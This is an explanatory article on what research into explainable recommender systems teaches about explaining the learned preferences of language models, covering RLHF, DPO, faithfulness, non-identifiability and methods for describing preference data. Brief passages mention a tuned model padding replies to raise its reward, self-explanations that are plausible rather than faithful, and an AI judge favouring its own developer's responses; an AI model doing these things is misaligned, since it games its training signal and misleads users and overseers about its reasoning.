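# What research on explainable recommender systems teaches about explaining the preferences of AI models

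## How recommenders and language models learn preferences, and what it means to explain one

A recommender system is software that predicts how much a person will like each item and shows them the items with the highest predicted scores. The items may be films, songs, products, news stories, jobs or other people. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use these systems, and many attach a short reason to a suggestion, such as a note that customers who bought one book also bought another. Researchers have studied these reasons for more than 25 years. In *Explainable Recommendation*, Zhang and Chen (2020) trace the idea to work published in 1999 and 2000.

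A preference-tuned language model also learns from people's choices. It produces text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another, and developers train it further on judgments of which of two or more responses is better. Models trained this way, including those behind today's chatbots, come to favour some kinds of answer over others. Users and developers want to know why, much as a shopper may wonder why a site keeps showing the same lamp. "Preference" here means a stable tendency to score or produce one kind of output above another, whether or not the model experiences anything.

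Both kinds of system turn choices into numerical scores, and the way they do it decides what there is to explain.

### Learning a taste from ratings

*A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists users, items and the interactions between them as the three inputs to a basic recommender. Interactions can be explicit, like a star rating or a written review, or implicit, like a click, a purchase or a long stay on a product's page. The software uses this record to predict how much a person will like each candidate item, then ranks the best ones in a short list. Some systems also add an explanation.

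Content-based filtering uses descriptions of items to match them to users. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the example of the Music Genome Project, used by the internet radio service Pandora. A trained analyst scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, and the service used these scores to match songs to listeners. Recommendations from such a system are easy to explain because listeners can understand the characteristics that produce the score, but describing the items takes a lot of work.

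Collaborative filtering uses only people's past behaviour, not descriptions of the items. In its user-based form, the software finds people whose past ratings resemble those of a viewer, say Joe, and predicts his rating of a new film from a weighted average of theirs. The item-based form compares films instead, treating two as neighbours if the same people tend to rate them alike. The neighbours of *Saving Private Ryan* might include war films, Spielberg films and Tom Hanks films, and the software predicts Joe's rating from his own ratings of those neighbours. Zhang and Chen point out that both methods are easy to explain in a sentence. Users can be told that people similar to them loved an item, or that it resembles things they loved before. The arithmetic behind these explanations is harder for an ordinary user to follow.

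Matrix factorization represents preferences in a form that users would find even harder to recognise. It gives each user and each item a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors all have the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results.

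predicted rating = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Here p belongs to the user and q to the item. Nobody decides in advance what the positions stand for. Training adjusts all the vectors at once to make this sum as small as possible over the ratings that people actually gave:

sum of (actual rating − p · q)² + λ(|p|² + |q|²)

The part with λ penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from memorising the known ratings at the expense of the unknown ones.

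Much of any rating doesn't depend on the match between person and film, so Koren and colleagues add three numbers to the dot product: the average rating over all films, how far this film's ratings differ from that average, and how far this user's ratings do. In their example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 below average. That gives 3.9 stars before the dot product is added. Suppose Joe's vector is (0.5, −0.4) and the vector for *Titanic* is (0.8, 0.5). The dot product is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, which raises the prediction to 4.1. If the site then displays "because it fits your taste", that explanation covers the 0.2 from the dot product but omits the 0.5 from the film's general popularity.

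People interpret the positions only after the model has learned them. When Koren and colleagues plotted the first two factors from Netflix's ratings, one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to more serious films with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to mainstream formula. They acknowledge that some factors may be completely uninterpretable. Applying the same rotation to all the user and item vectors also leaves every dot product and the penalty unchanged, so the ratings determine the predictions without determining which directions deserve a name. Zhang and Chen describe the resulting problem for designers, who can hardly offer a user the literal reason for a recommendation, which is that the item got a higher score.

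Some recommenders learn to rank items instead of predicting star ratings. Bayesian personalized ranking, which Ge and colleagues give as a leading example of learning to rank, takes pairs of items and learns which one to place higher for a given user. Language models learn preferences in much the same way.

### Learning a preference from comparisons

After its first stage of training, a language model mostly just continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then added unrelated dates and scraps of web page. Developers first train such a model on sample questions and answers, so that it replies to a prompt instead of continuing it. Preference tuning usually comes next. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses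 to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one.

In early work at the AI company Anthropic, labellers talked with the model, saw two candidate replies and marked their choice on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Training then used only which reply they preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. Lambert stresses that the chosen reply only has to be better than the other, and that both may be wrong.

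To turn pairs into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

chance of preferring A to B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have refitted to output a single number, and they train it to make the following loss small on average over the preference pairs:

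loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, training moves the scores to reverse the order. The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

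Reinforcement learning then uses this score to change the language model. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, normally the same model before this stage. A large β keeps the two close, and a small β lets the tuned model move further to increase reward. Some limit is necessary because the reward model only approximates what labellers wanted, and it is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

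Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result. The best solution to the objective above takes each response's reference probability, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take logarithms, solve for the reward, and the result is

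r(x, y) = β log( tuned(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

where tuned(y | x) and ref(y | x) are the probabilities that the two models give to response y. Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It sums over every possible response and is expensive even to estimate, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

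loss = −log σ( β log( tuned(chosen | x) / ref(chosen | x) ) − β log( tuned(rejected | x) / ref(rejected | x) ) )

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). For example, if β is 0.1 and tuning makes response A 20 times as probable as before and response B one-twentieth as probable, the implied rewards are about 0.3 and −0.3, leaving out the prompt term. The implied chance of preferring A is then σ(0.6), or about 65%.

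This formula is useful for explaining a preference because it gives a score even where no reward model exists. We cannot use it to compare responses to different prompts, because Z(x) differs between them. The score also measures how tuning changed the model, so a habit that the model had before tuning and kept at the same strength gets a log ratio of zero, however often it shows up. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the match between the two training methods as dependent on an implicit assumption, so the implied reward of a DPO-trained model may differ from the one that RLHF would have learned from the same pairs.

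Neither method makes up all of current training. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Where answers can't be checked automatically, the two dominant forms of supervision are preference comparisons and rubrics (written criteria for a good answer), according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes methods that replace human labels with feedback from an AI. A prominent example is constitutional AI, in which written principles guide that feedback.

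### Three things that "why" can ask

Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. An early language model answers in one sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room. The modern answer has headings, numbered steps for tonight, a list of daily habits and a closing rule of thumb.

A user who receives the long answer and asks why may want to know what in the prompt or the response led to this form rather than another. The user may instead be asking what the model favours in general, for instance whether it tends to use headings and lists across thousands of prompts, even where a sentence would do. Or the user may be asking what in training made the model favour that style. Perhaps labellers consistently picked the more elaborate of two replies, their instructions asked for structure, or the habit predates the preference tuning. All three are plausible, since Lambert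 lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases of preference data.

An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. A model may favour lists in general and still have produced this particular list because the user asked for steps. Labellers may have chosen long replies because those happened to be more accurate, but training may still have raised the score given to length. Each question also needs different evidence. An explanation of a single output can be checked with a counterfactual test, by changing the factor it names and seeing whether the output changes as it implies. A general tendency has to be measured over many outputs. Testing a claim about training ideally means training again without the suspected data.

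The same split applies to Joe's recommendations. One can ask why the system recommended *Titanic* tonight, what it favours for Joe or for everybody, and which ratings, Joe's or strangers', shaped its vectors. With item-based collaborative filtering, one explanation can nearly answer the first and third questions together, because it can cite the ratings that the system averaged. Matrix factorization loses that link because training combines millions of ratings into the vectors, and no single rating can be picked out afterwards. The preference pairs used to train a language model are even harder to recover from its parameters.

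### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

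People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure plausibility instead, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

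Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions beneath the tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently then counts as unfaithful.
- A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
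- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This licenses the test of deleting the parts that an explanation names and watching whether the output changes.

All three are open to doubt. Two programs can reach the same answers in different ways, and the words of a sentence seldom contribute independently. Any explanation simpler than the model also loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg regard strict faithfulness as an unrealistic goal and want faithfulness measured by degree, for particular tasks and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

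An explanation is a rationalization if it gives a plausible reason for an output but that reason did not produce the output. People rationalize too. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) links the pursuit of plausible AI explanations to a view of human explanations as stories people tell afterwards to justify their actions. It treats plausibility as one of the explainer's incentives rather than a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it in AI is an ethical issue.

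Explanations can also be built-in or post-hoc. A built-in explanation comes from the mechanism that makes the prediction. One of Zhang and Chen's examples is the Explicit Factor Model (2014), a variant of matrix factorization that aligns positions in its vectors with explicit product features, so the system can cite a feature it used to compute the score. A separate process produces a post-hoc explanation after the output, so the recommender itself can remain a black box. Zhang and Chen liken built-in explanations to when people reason their way to a decision and can say how, and post-hoc explanations to when they decide first and look for reasons later.

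A post-hoc explanation can be faithful rather than a rationalization, because a separate process can identify the right cause and a counterfactual test can show that it did. Built-in explanations are not always faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention weights, the numbers by which a network weights the parts of its input. Some researchers had treated these as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on whether they show what drove the prediction.

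Nor is faithfulness the only thing that a designer may want. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims:

- Transparency: show how the system arrives at its suggestions.
- Scrutability: give users a way to correct the system's mistakes.
- Trust: make people more confident in the system.
- Effectiveness: help people choose items that turn out to suit them.
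- Persuasiveness: get people to try the item or buy it.
- Efficiency: shorten the time that a decision takes.
- Satisfaction: make the system easier or more pleasant to use.

Only transparency directly requires a faithful explanation. Scrutability depends on one indirectly, since a user who corrects a reason the system never used will see no improvement. The other five aims don't require one. Tintarev and Masthoff observe that "It is a funny comedy" may help someone decide well even when the recommender worked purely from other people's ratings. The sentence is fine as a description of the film, but it would be a rationalization if given as the reason the system recommended it. The aims can also conflict. Showing users how the system works may lower their trust if they dislike what they see, and making an explanation more persuasive may reduce its effectiveness.

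### Where the two fields differ

A recommender explains a person's own taste to that person. When it tells Joe why it suggested *Titanic*, he can check the explanation against what he knows of his taste, and he can watch the film to see whether the explanation holds up. He can't see whether the software actually used that reason. Someone who asks a chatbot why it favours numbered lists has even less to go on, because the preference isn't their own and nothing in their experience confirms or refutes the reply.

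The chatbot's preference also combines the judgments of many annotators. Matrix factorization keeps a vector for every user, whereas a standard reward model gives each reply one score for everybody. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators prefer the shorter of two replies and 30 prefer the longer. The best-fitting scores put the shorter reply 0.85 ahead, because σ(0.85) ≈ 0.7. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators each chose the shorter reply seven times in ten, so an explanation that starts from the score can't show whether the annotators disagreed with each other or were individually undecided.

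*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) begins its objections to RLHF with the question "Whose human feedback?" and finds that providers disclose little about the process. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the data for the most popular models, and it is still unclear whether those workers follow their instructions or their own values. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders who ask what in training made a model favour something will therefore rarely have the data to examine.

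The last difference is what writes the explanation. Older recommenders typically fill in a template or use a separate component, while a language model explains its answer with the same tuned model that produced it. Nothing forces this self-report to match the computation, so it is not a built-in explanation in the sense above, and no separate component examines the answer either. Tuning may make matters worse, because labellers judge explanations by reading them, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that the objectives of RLHF could be at odds with faithful self-explanation. This is a hypothesis about incentives, and experiments are needed to find out how often self-reports are wrong.

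The two fields are converging on this last point. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes recommenders in which a language model picks the items itself and others in which it assists a conventional system, and cites deployments at ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon. Language models can give these systems readable justifications, but they may also invent content. A shopper who asks such a recommender why it suggested a lamp is in much the same position as the chatbot's user, except that the shopper can still judge whether the lamp is worth having.

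## What choices alone can reveal about the reasons behind them

Recommenders and reward models learn from records of what people chose, and those records rarely include a reason. Researchers who want the reasons have to infer them from the choices, which is often impossible because very different reasons can lead to the same choices. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when several values would fit the data equally well, however much data they collect.

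### Dividing up a predicted rating

A matrix factorization model with two factors might represent a user as (2, 1) and a film as (1, 3). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, with factor 1 contributing 2 and factor 2 contributing 3. If the designers have decided that factor 2 stands for strong characters, the site might tell the user that it suggested the film mainly for its characters.

Now rotate both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees.

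| | User | Film | From factor 1 | From factor 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After | (2.12, −0.71) | (2.83, 1.41) | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The score is still 5, but factor 1 now contributes more than 5 and factor 2 lowers the total. As the previous section noted, rotating all the users and films together changes no prediction, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either version. Which factor was responsible for a recommendation therefore depends on the choice of axes.

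Some explanations avoid this problem. A rotation doesn't change the total score or the average ratings that Koren and colleagues add to it. It also preserves the angle between two films' vectors, so "because you liked a similar film" is still meaningful, unlike "because of factor 2".

However, some developers train with a penalty on the product of the user and item vectors instead of on the vectors themselves, which can make similarity arbitrary for a different reason. They could multiply the first number in every user vector by 10 and divide the first number in every item vector by 10 without changing the predictions or the penalty. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0.6. The division raises it to 0.97.

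*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that in one special case a permissible scaling makes every item similar only to itself. The penalty on vector lengths described in the previous section rules out this rescaling, but the paper leaves open whether the penalty produces the best similarities. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts that rescaling changes the similarities and argues that normalization removes the freedom to rescale.

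In practice, training the same model twice can change more than the axes. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021), Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues trained ten copies of each of three matrix factorization models on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. If the copies had differed only by a rotation, they would all have recommended the same items. On the BookCrossing dataset, their top-ten lists overlapped by only 5% to 28%, depending on the model, where overlap is the share of all items on either list that appear on both. The highest overlap on any of the five datasets was 78%.

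The vectors of less popular items varied most, because training updates them too rarely to erase their random starting values. Many explanation methods look for similarities between vectors, and Gabbolini and colleagues warn that this instability may undermine them. A user could get a different film and a different reason for it only because the company retrained its model.

Designers can fix the axes by adding information that isn't in the ratings. For example, the Explicit Factor Model's labels are meaningful because its designers tied positions in the vectors to product features.

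### Two qualities that always come together

Reward models have a similar problem with the qualities of a response. Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding its length and detail, each multiplied by a weight. In every preference pair, one response is 1 unit longer and 1 unit more detailed than the other, and labellers choose it 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate corresponds to a gap of 1 between the two scores, which any two weights that add up to 1 will produce.

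| Weights (length, detail) | Chance of choosing a longer, more detailed response | Chance of choosing a longer response with no more detail |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 62% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 50% |
| (3, −2) | 73% | 95% |

All four models fit the labels equally well, including the last one, which penalises detail. A million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them. Training still produces one set of weights, and a penalty on large weights would favour (0.5, 0.5), because those weights have the smallest sum of squares. Someone who read them off the trained model might report that labellers care equally about length and detail, when the even split came from the penalty. A counterfactual test could distinguish the models by pairing a response with a padded version of itself.

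Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that predicting preferences between new responses requires a dataset in which every combination of the relevant qualities has some chance of appearing. Nobody can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated qualities, and separating the effects of strongly correlated ones takes a lot of data. Real datasets contain many such correlations. For example, work-related prompts tend to draw formal replies, so annotators seldom judge an informal reply to a work question.

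They also point out that in many datasets, people judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts are more likely to ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon, and prefer that level of detail because of their profession. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score jargon itself highly, and so favour it for patients too. Collecting more data in the same way would repeat the error. Assigning prompts to people at random would remove this source of bias, although experts and patients would still disagree about jargon.

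Being unable to tell which reasons produced a set of choices doesn't always matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons even with infinite data. This ambiguity is harmless, in the paper's terms, if all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, someone who only wants to predict choices between responses where length and detail go together can use any row of the table.

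The ambiguity is a problem for an explanation, because explaining the choices means picking a row. It can also be a problem for reinforcement learning. The language model may learn to write longer replies with no more detail, which would raise its reward under the weights (1, 0) but leave it unchanged under (0, 1).

### Choices that people would not endorse

Even when we know which quality people were responding to, their choice may not reflect what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they have been keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the Doritos always get eaten and orders larger and larger bags. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more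 Doritos than they want to.

They call a task an "inversion problem" when its goal depends on a mental state that the data doesn't measure and that has to be inferred from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn echo times into distances only because physics describes how sound travels through water. Inferring preferences from clicks likewise requires a theory of how preferences produce clicks, and more clicks can't replace that theory.

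Kleinberg and colleagues cite an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The Feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race in the United States or another religion in India, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The bias didn't appear in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the Feed had learned from automatic reactions. If Facebook had told a user that a post ranked high because they often engage with that friend, the explanation would have been faithful to the software but misleading about what the user wanted.

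The same can happen with preference labels. Someone who compares two long replies at the end of a shift may pick the one that looks better organised, but might choose differently after reading both closely. Kleinberg and colleagues note that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. Software trained on their diagnoses learns those errors along with their expertise, and the researchers know of no system for automating medical judgments that accounts for fatigue.

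*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a general principle, such as preferring the simplest account, can't recover a person's true preferences from their behaviour. The paper describes behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions, both of which are unknown. If a labeller always picks the longer reply, for example, three explanations fit the behaviour perfectly: the labeller likes long replies and chooses well, dislikes them and chooses badly every time, or has no preference and follows a fixed rule.

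The strange accounts aren't more complicated, either. Reversing both what someone wants and how they choose gives the same behaviour and adds almost no complexity. Measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program, Armstrong and Mindermann find that some absurd accounts are among the simplest. They acknowledge that this part of the argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. They conclude that anyone inferring preferences has to assume something they can't learn from the behaviour, for instance that people usually choose what they like. They add that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions.

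Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. Platforms can compare quick behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading an article to the end or commenting on it. A large gap between the two marks content where clicks are a poor guide to what users want. Platforms can also survey a small number of users about what they want, learn how the answers relate to behaviour, and use this to infer what other users want. Search engines already correct for people's habit of clicking on whatever comes first. Each of these remedies needs a theory or another kind of evidence in addition to the choices themselves.

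### Describing preference data in words

Several groups have tried to turn preference data into a readable list of what annotators favour. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method, which reverses constitutional AI by working back from judgments to principles. A language model reads each preference pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar principles, tests whether each one helps a language model reproduce the annotators' choices, and keeps those that help most.

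Findeis and colleagues tested the method on a dataset whose labels they had reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a list of principles, and with 66% when given principles drawn from 65 other pairs. The lists therefore contained information about the labels, but a different list might have worked as well. Findeis and colleagues describe the result as a lossy and non-unique compression of the data.

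Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method known as WIMHF that starts from the differences between responses. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Here it has 32 features, and on average four are active for any pair.
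2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies this description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its actual values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how well each feature predicts the annotators' choices, holding the difference in length constant.

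Allowing only a few active features at a time also helps with the rotation problem. Rotating the features would spread most differences between responses over many features, and the network couldn't represent those differences with only four. When Movva and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, most features had a close counterpart in the new run. Sparse features are also easier to describe. On average, 19.6 of the 32 passed the test in step 2, compared with 4.9 for principal components, a standard way of finding the directions in which data varies most. All this depends on the assumption that two responses differ in only a few ways that people would notice.

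Without using the annotators' choices, the first two steps identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features that vary between the responses in a pair. If both responses in every pair express secular values, we can't learn from the dataset whether annotators prefer secular or traditional ones. The third step identifies expressed preferences, the features that predict which response annotators chose.

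Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show why this distinction is useful. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four replies with diverse values, and those differ more in topic and content. Developers can check which features vary before paying for labels, but a feature also has to vary independently of the others, as the example of length and detail shows.

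### What the descriptions found

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found in five of them, with the change in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
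| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses actionable steps over mindset advice | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
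| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, but lower it in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. Developers often mix several datasets when they tune a model, so "the annotators" may not have shared a single preference.

Movva and colleagues used the AUC to measure how much these features leave out. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. A few readable features therefore achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third may include qualities that matter a great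 deal to annotators but that embeddings capture poorly.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. Across 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

The features match annotators' explanations well above the one in three expected by chance, so they capture something annotators notice. But an active feature is only a way in which the two responses differ, and an annotator explaining a choice will naturally mention a difference whether or not it influenced them. Movva and colleagues also point out that people often can't describe their reasoning accurately. The features and the explanations could therefore agree and both be wrong about what caused the choice.

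Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings measure plausibility, as the previous section uses the term.

The result for sustainability shows how easily a true description can mislead. Responses that stress sustainability do much worse in Community Alignment, but when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that it was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The result doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators don't care about the environment, and 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. This is the same problem as with length and detail, but in real data. A reward model that penalises sustainability and one that penalises irrelevance would predict these labels about equally well, but they would score responses differently if someone asked how to make a house greener.

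Researchers can sometimes rule out an alternative explanation using only the existing data. LMArena users tend to vote against responses that avoid sexual content. This might only reflect a dislike of refusals, but the effect remained when Movva and colleagues controlled for refusals, and again when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal. Such checks work only for explanations that researchers have thought of and can measure.

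Data about individual annotators can also reveal minority preferences. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses written in paragraphs do far worse than responses with bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. They could find this minority because the dataset records who made each choice. A standard reward model ignores that information.

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure whether any of the features affects people's choices, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it causes those choices. The features therefore only suggest why the annotators chose as they did, but they make a good list of what a language model may have learned from the data. To find out which ones it did learn, researchers have to intervene, for example by editing the responses or, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals, by changing labels and training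 again.

### Describing the preferences of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and the same method can describe what those models favour. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of responses that people had already compared. All three models favoured responses that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to favour flexibility and uncertainty. Claude was the only judge, human or AI, to mark down responses that expressed a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI.

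GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of the questions from the site's legal and academic forums, compared with roughly 70% on the general data. On legal questions, users liked replies that pointed to outside resources and encouraged people to act for themselves, for instance by suing or installing surveillance cameras, while GPT-5.1 preferred replies that clarified the facts or the formal process.

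Wedgwood and colleagues also found a tradeoff between readability and predictive power. The sparse autoencoder gave 18 readable features out of 32, and these predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. When the researchers trained a network to predict the choices and used its internal features, the AUC rose to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 features were readable. Much of what predicts an AI judge's choices therefore can't be described briefly, at least with the methods they tried. A list of 18 readable preferences may be accurate and still leave out most of what determines the verdicts.

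The readable features can also suggest explanations for a known bias. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose OpenAI's response and people didn't, the two responses also differed in whether they refused a harmful request. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains part of the bias. That is a reasonable guess, but the responses surely differed in other ways too.

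### Starting from the reasons people might give

People rarely consider every possible explanation of a choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the student likes small classes or the liberal arts, and nobody would suggest that the student prefers names near the start of the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no such common sense and treats all the differences between two options as equally plausible reasons. Language models, however, do tend to give sensible reasons when asked to explain a choice in words. Wojtowicz and colleagues use those reasons to guide the learning of preferences, in five stages:

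1. Sample pairs of options, from very similar to very different ones.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each option.
3. Have a language model condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. One dimension for films is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* at the low end and *The Color Purple* at the high end.
4. Score all the options on each dimension. A language model compares them two at a time, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its verdicts into scores.
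5. Find the direction in the embedding that best matches each dimension's scores.

A preference model can then learn ten named weights for a person instead of the 4,096 unnamed ones the full embedding would need. Restricting the model to these ten adds the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is necessary. It limits the possible reasons in advance to those the language model treats as sensible.

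Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the approach in two preregistered experiments (they published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand), one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices. In a group that only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted choices held back from training better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak comparison, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the same number of principal components. Using readable dimensions therefore didn't reduce accuracy here, at least when the model had only 20 choices to learn from.

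Other participants could correct the model's inferences. After each choice, they saw three statements about what the model would infer from it. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". For dilemmas, keeping or removing statements raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points, and changing their strength raised it by 2.3. For films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, while keeping or removing statements made no detectable difference (−0.7). The corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices.

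At the end, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their corrections and one that didn't. Every group preferred the one with corrections. The film participants who had kept or removed statements clearly preferred it, by 1.07 on a six-point scale, even though their corrections hadn't made the model any better at predicting their choices. They may have preferred it because they recognised an account they had helped to write.

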